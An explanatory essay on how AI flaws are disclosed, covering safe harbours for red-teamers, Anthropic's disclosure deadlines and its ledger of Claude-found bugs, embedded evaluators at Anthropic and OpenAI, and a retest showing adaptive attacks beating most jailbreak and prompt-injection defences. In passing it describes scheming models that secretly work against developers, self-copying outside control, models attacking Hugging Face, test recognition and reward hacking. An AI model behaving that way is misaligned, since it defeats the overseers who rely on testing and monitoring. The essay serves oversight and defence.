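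A single flaw can also affect many companies. The researchers who extracted the final layer had to notify every vulnerable service they knew of, and warned several others in case a variation of the attack worked there. Companies that build on the same standard can also share flaws. In November 2026 a security firm, Alt Security, announced that it had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants to other computer systems. The owners had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many it had reported privately remained unfixed, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026).

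Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that AI developers need a way to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Competition gives them a reason not to share this information, since a company that warns its rivals saves them the work of finding the flaw.

A description of the flaw may be dangerous. Other researchers may need the exact prompt to check a jailbreak, but that prompt is all an attacker needs to use it. Carlini and colleagues defend publication by arguing that malicious people will probably find simple attacks anyway. They had some evidence for this, since another research group found the same weakness at about the same time. The argument is weaker for attacks that take rare expertise to discover. When a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, possessing the evidence can be a crime, so a researcher may have no lawful way to prove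 the flaw exists.

### Flaws that a company finds itself

A company's own red team may find the same flaws earlier, but then no outsider sets a deadline for fixing or publishing them. If Nasr had worked for OpenAI, the company might have disclosed ChatGPT's memorization of training data in a sentence of a system card, or not at all. Employees may have to wait for permission to publish, as at DeepMind, and companies can redact parts of some outside evaluators' reports.

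System cards from 2026 report results for many kinds of attack but often leave out who ran the tests and who approved the release. Reporting these results is also not the same as disclosing particular flaws. For example, Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 shows a steep fall in successful jailbreaks on one test but omits when Meta first learned of the attacks, how long they had worked on the earlier model, and whether the company had rejected a proposed fix. Outside researchers routinely publish a timeline, and companies could do the same for flaws they have already repaired.

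### A safe harbour for outside researchers

Outside researchers can set a disclosure deadline, but attacking a model often breaks its terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), 23 researchers reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

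The researchers proposed that companies make two promises:

- **Legal safe harbour.** The company will not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In the United States, this would cover claims under the laws against unauthorised computer access and against bypassing copyright protection.
- **Technical safe harbour.** The company will make reasonable efforts not to suspend these people's accounts, and it will restore an account if it suspends one by mistake.

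In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues would base protection on a person's conduct, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it, even if they called themselves a researcher. Protection therefore depends heavily on who judges good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgement to themselves, which left a researcher with an embarrassing result poorly protected. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest independent appeals, or letting universities and other trusted organisations approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. The second option would scale well, but it might not help someone like the artist, who has no university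 to vouch for him.

The proposal relies largely on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, and withholds most details of the suspensions to protect people's anonymity. It shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the researchers still found the wording ambiguous.

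### One report for many companies

A researcher who feels safe enough to report a flaw still has to find the right place to send it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres that would pass each report to everyone affected. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for disclosing AI flaws. Before building it, the team compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The systems' forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with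 competitors, even when other models could have the same flaw.

One tool for reporting AI flaws has researchers state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool stops the submission and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Otherwise it produces a standard report, with as few as six required answers, and can send it to the recipients the researcher selects from dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases. The tool does not store reports centrally because a collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers.

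Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the consultation, and several organisations have agreed to receive reports through the tool. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. The tool cannot make a company reply, and Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What companies and the law offer now

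Some companies pay for reports through bug bounties, often run by outside platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The table summarises four company channels, using the comparison in *FLARE-AI*.

| Channel | What it accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
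| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content-reporting form | Safety incidents | No | No |

A "yes" in the last column can come with conditions. In its HackerOne terms, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it also tells them not to let anyone else know that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. That clause sets no deadline for giving permission, although the terms also refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

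Disclosure options also depend on the type of flaw. Google recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme, and it sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. A researcher who gets a model to produce something harmful may therefore have fewer options for reporting it than one who finds a way into someone's account.

Companies have reasonable grounds for such limits. Anthropic says it wants to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others before a fix is ready. Bans on jailbreaking also deter people who actually want the harmful answers, and a company cannot easily tell them apart from researchers by their prompts. OpenAI has cited competition and safety as reasons for keeping technical details of its models secret. The risk to users justifies delaying disclosure while the company works on a fix, but it is a poor reason for letting the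 company wait as long as it likes.

Legal protection for researchers is patchy. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers. It was also written for security flaws, so it may not cover tests for hate speech or bias.

The EU's AI Act will require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed its rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report serious incidents involving their most powerful models, and not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. This protection for evaluators is close to a safe harbour, but it is meant for those the company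 has given access to. A duty to report incidents may also not cover a flaw that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Flaws that Claude finds in other people's software

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's software, focusing on widely used programs, many of them open-source and maintained by volunteers. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model for the same purpose. These organisations at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, but in May Anthropic began letting them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026).

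Anthropic sets the deadline when it reports a flaw to someone else. In November 2026, its red team announced shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the old and new rules.

| Anthropic's rule | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
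| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait for a reply before contacting an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait after a fix before publishing full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

The 90-day custom was based on the assumption that a flaw would probably stay secret while the software's owner worked on a fix. AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw in the meantime (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, also plans to shorten its deadline, to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*).

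Anthropic's full policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is more flexible than the table suggests. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic may allow longer for an unusually difficult repair. Anthropic also tries to include a proposed fix and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software.

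Anthropic also keeps a public ledger where, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the original entry. Anthropic could use the same method to record flaws in Claude without describing the attacks, and outsiders would eventually see how long each flaw had taken to fix.

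The ledger shows a large backlog. By 2 November 2026, Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to the dashboard Anthropic (2026) publishes with the ledger. Outside security firms had reviewed only about one in six and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of them. Anthropic says human review is what slows the process down.

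The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the same ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's (2026) Infosecurity Magazine article, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, about 4% of the reported flaws had been fixed, compared with about 12% by Anthropic's. Delays in updating individual ledger entries may explain part of the gap.

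VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) goes too far in calling 217 fixes out of 37,966 possible flaws "a staggering failure", because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about. The ledger also leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and quietly repair in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

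According to VulnCheck, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to the ledger between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes the rise in duplicates to the delay, because the longer a flaw waits, the more likely someone else is to find and report it.

In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that lets open-source maintainers request a search of their own code and check the results themselves. This avoids the shortage of reviewers but gives maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. These results show why maintainers might come to dread such reports. They don't disprove the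 94.2% rate, because they come from only one project and that rate comes from a different review process.

The shorter deadlines will soon add to the pressure. Anthropic has not published some critical and high-severity flaws that have passed the old 90-day limit. 凤凰网 reports that it is giving maintainers of the affected software 30 more days and will start publishing any flaws that remain unfixed on 1 January 2027. Users can then protect themselves, for example by switching off the software, but attackers will also be able to read the published entries.

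## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside researchers who find a flaw in a released model can set a deadline for publishing it, but they usually cannot examine a model that the company uses only internally or ask its engineers what happened during training. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outsiders some of this access. These embedded evaluators work inside the company and use its internal systems, but another organisation employs them. They mostly examine a company's evidence that its models are safe, though some also attack its defences as a red team would.

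### Why evaluators wanted inside access

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. A company's own staff may use a model long before customers do, so a scheming model could start running copies of itself outside the company's control, or corrupt the training of its successor, before outside evaluators test it.

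The danger also depends on how the company uses the model. An evaluator who can only send prompts cannot find out whether the company monitors every copy in use, or how staff respond to alerts. Models that recognise a test are another problem, which Apollo had encountered during its three days with GPT-6 Astra.

Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it stands to gain from wider access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. Anthropic's auditing exercise had also already shown that a team might find little through prompts alone.

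METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, even though the companies' own staff had presumably had much longer to find them.

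### How companies controlled earlier reports

In June 2026 METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, noting that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. This fits the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, which require assessors to get its written approval to publish. Lawyers might reasonably check such a post for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why an independent assessment should need approval from communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's image, even if they changed nothing.

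METR had slightly more freedom in a broader study that spring. Participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. The study assessed whole companies and did not depend on a product launch, so METR could repeat it at regular intervals.

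In May 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed a report Anthropic had published in February on the risks of AI doing AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed how people used its model, but METR thought the results were little evidence of the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording of the survey and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, so its willingness to publish this criticism shows at least some independence.

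### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wanted each leading company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, compared the team to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day.

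OpenAI soon published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one principle, a company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This is the idea behind coordinated disclosure. Delaying publication makes sense for a gap in a monitoring system, which someone could exploit, but much less for a finding that a company's safety argument is weak.

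At the end of September, Apollo Research welcomed the companies' commitments in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or staff, or if the people deciding how to develop a model ignored them. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results.

### What the companies agreed to

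Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company computers and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require what it describes as narrow redactions.

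On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own subject and limits. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two fixed-length OpenAI pilots.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people | Team members whom OpenAI has approved |
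| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
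| What evaluators can disclose about redactions | Whether important findings depended on removed information | How redactions affected the conclusions | Whether restrictions significantly affected the conclusions |

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. These evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence about its models' safety could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to see this evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

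Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability may be difficult here, because another organisation cannot repeat a test that depends on internal records only six outsiders have seen.

### The four pilots at OpenAI

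Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim supports the others because OpenAI's monitoring partly depends on reading what models write before they act.

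Apollo will publish two reports, and it can list the questions it was unable to answer. If an OpenAI employee tells an evaluator something important in conversation, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee's warning may reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

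METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, so the model may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. METR can question versions of the model saved during training, read records of its attempts and compare them with what OpenAI's monitoring caught. It chooses its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on another assessment of the monitoring.

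Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

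However, Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. Apollo's main argument for embedding was that some of the worst dangers arise in models before their release. If Transluce found that such a model deceives its overseers, it could tell only OpenAI and the board committee. If OpenAI then cancelled the model, as it did GPT-6.1 Astra, the public might never learn of the finding, though the committee could still act on it.

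Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an independent assessment. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems fair. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not expect Goodfire to give a verdict on them.

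### Money, shares and future jobs

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies for its assessments. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others have provided access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for using a model. Anthropic, for example, supplied free tokens for METR's autumn assessment. Transluce and its staff are also taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. OpenAI offered every assessor compensation under its earlier contracts.

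Donations do not make an evaluator fully independent, because a company that pays it nothing can still end its access, and METR could not do this work without access. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's finances probably meet that standard, but its operational independence is harder to judge because it relies on Anthropic's data.

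Share ownership is a more direct conflict of interest, because an evaluator with shares in a company could lose money by reporting a serious problem. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of it. In a different case, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz treats the refusal as evidence of Goodfire's motives, and it does suggest that the firm values its independence. However, Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI may make another offer.

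Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work at its offices, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some control over who enters its buildings, but if OpenAI could reject critics, it would be choosing its own assessors. Transluce should therefore say publicly if OpenAI turns anyone down.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between employers. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI may be as cautious as a fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic, and one who has just left OpenAI may have to judge a former colleague's work. A wait of a few weeks would do little about either problem, but a wait of several years might discourage good people from becoming evaluators, because few companies need their skills.

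METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from Constellation, which helps run Anthropic's fellowships and hosts some AI company staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and compares METR to an accounting firm. Auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audit, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under that standard.

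Gyges's more important objection is that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank examiner has legal powers and does not need the bank's permission to return the next day, so Amodei's comparison makes his scheme sound stronger than it is. But Gyges goes too far in calling the plan so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR had already publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and it criticised the company again in November.

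### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the first substantial test of these arrangements, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use.

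METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. By that measure, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

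METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR confidently ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation. Anthropic treats computing and training information as something it cannot share publicly, so readers may have to trust METR on this point.

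Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

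That reason is plausible. A study of how one company doubled its pace could be very useful to a rival, and helping rivals speed up would work against Amodei's call for a slower industry. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to control what appeared. Outsiders who see a gap in a report cannot tell which reason explains it.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It disclosed both, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore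 have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence, but no other expert outside the company can examine it.

The redactions seem to conflict with Anthropic's promise, three weeks earlier, to keep them narrow. METR's study began two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the two may have had different terms. A rule can also cover a narrow kind of information and still remove most of a particular report. If the best evidence about the speed of research is also what competitors would most like to know, a rule against helping competitors will remove it.

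METR still told the public something that Anthropic had not. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report, which was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but a reader would probably have imagined a number well below two.

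METR concluded that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR described every redaction important to these conclusions.

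This is the best argument for embedded evaluators so far. An outsider with a customer's account could not have compared the two versions of the report, and an employee who noticed the difference would probably have needed permission to mention it. METR's study also prompted calls for new regulation of AI that improves itself. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central estimate, though, and its own staff partly disagreed about that estimate.

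### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to that, and several critics think the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

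Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further. Employees worried about management may be especially reluctant to let OpenAI know they are talking to an evaluator. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. She also complained that no assessor could read employees' Slack messages.

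OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

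OpenAI has good reasons for some of these limits. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a leak from one evaluator could expose two competitors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A company also cannot let every outsider read every private message, because some will concern customers or employees' health.

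These reasons justify caution, but the pilots' published terms still fall short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its more general commitments to the White House. He also welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and, in his view, chose four good organisations. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. The terms of that assessment should show whether OpenAI was starting cautiously or had quietly lowered its ambitions.

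Apollo's four claims are specific enough for readers to see whether it reached a conclusion on each, while six people free to look at anything might spend months without reaching one. But OpenAI had a say in choosing the claims, and an evaluator confined to them may have to ignore a more worrying lead.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In October NPR reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with METR, which they denied. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators.

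One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face incident. After OpenAI announced its pilots, he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access and were not hired for one specific job. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows the work first-hand but is in a dispute with the company, so his account of its intentions calls for more caution than his description of what auditors need.

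Outsiders cannot judge who is right about the dismissals without knowing what the three researchers shared. A company can legitimately punish an employee for giving away trade secrets, even to a nonprofit. It would be much more serious if OpenAI had fired people for telling an evaluator about a safety problem the evaluator had come to investigate.

In either case, the dismissals could discourage other employees from helping evaluators, as critics warned. Evaluators depend on employees to explain confusing records and point out missing ones. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with METR may decide to answer only the question asked. OpenAI's list of approved employees could help a little, since people on it know they may talk. It would help more if OpenAI also told them in writing which subjects they may discuss and promised not to punish honest mistakes.

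### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

Both companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cites the accord in its announcement about METR, and OpenAI presents its four pilots as a way of keeping the pledge. The wording is loose enough that a six-week visit would satisfy it as well as a permanent team. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, so a company that did less would probably have more to fear from its critics than from the government.

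The law requires less than Amodei and Altman promised in September. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Neither the act nor the code gives outside evaluators a right to work inside a company, so METR's six staff can stay at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic wants them there.

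## Whether movement between universities and companies strengthens scrutiny

In 2023 Milad Nasr, then at Google DeepMind, noticed that ChatGPT would sometimes repeat its training data. By October 2025 he was working for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. His move gave OpenAI someone who knew from experience how its model could fail. It also left one fewer expert outside the company who could find a flaw and give OpenAI 90 days to fix it.

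Many people who attack AI models have similarly moved from a university to a company or from one company to another. Whether the public gains depends on what they can do inside a company that they could not do outside, and on who is left outside to check the companies' work.

### What researchers can do inside a company

The best argument for researchers moving from universities to companies is that employees can test a model months before customers receive it and may be able to search its training data. When Anthropic planted a hidden aim in a model, the three teams with that kind of access found the aim, and the one team without such access did not.

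An employee can also get a flaw fixed before release. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that DeepMind's researchers had developed, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after bad results in its internal tests. A professor with an ordinary customer account cannot retrain a model, and millions of people may be using it by the time the professor's paper comes out. Carlini chose Anthropic mainly for this reason.

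Academics also bring habits from adversarial machine learning, where researchers have spent years breaking each other's defences. A product team with a deadline has less reason to be as suspicious of its own defences.

### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence that these habits survive inside companies. Six of the 14 researchers worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Two came from HackAPrompt, which organised the contest described below, and the others from ETH Zurich, Northeastern University and the AI Sequrity Company.

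Researchers retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers thought the original tests were too easy, because the tests either replayed a fixed list of old attacks or ran a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence. They criticised Meta and xAI, among others, for relying on such lists.

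For each defence, the team picked the kind of adaptive attack it thought most likely to work and allowed itself plenty of computing power. Most of the attacks came from programs that refine a prompt by trial and error, like those DeepMind used on Gemini. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand, in case a program had only exploited a flaw in the automatic scoring.

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
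|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for each |
| | RPO | 96% and 98%, with two methods |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for tampering | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
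| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of a standard set of old attacks. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers didn't test them all the same way. A broken defence may still be worth having. The researchers recommend filters as one layer of protection, since filters stop some careless attackers.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This doesn't show that a typical contestant beat the program. The result may also be out of date. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, Zico Kolter of the security company Gray Swan said that its automated attacker, Shade, was now quite a bit better than people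 at breaking models. His co-founder Matt Fredrikson added that this was true for a fixed amount of time and a specific set of tasks.

#### What the collaboration added

Nasr, at OpenAI, built an attacker that learns from its successes, and Carlini, at Anthropic, ran attacks that use a model's internal calculations. Chawin Sitawarin, at Google DeepMind, developed the automated search after two colleagues demonstrated AlphaEvolve, a Google system. HackAPrompt's staff ran the contest, which they had proposed with Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich.

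Three of the DeepMind researchers had independently suggested an attack like the one Nasr and Carlini proposed, so without the joint project the companies could easily have duplicated each other's work. The result was probably also harder to suppress because the researchers had several employers, and a company that disliked it would have had to persuade its competitors to drop it too.

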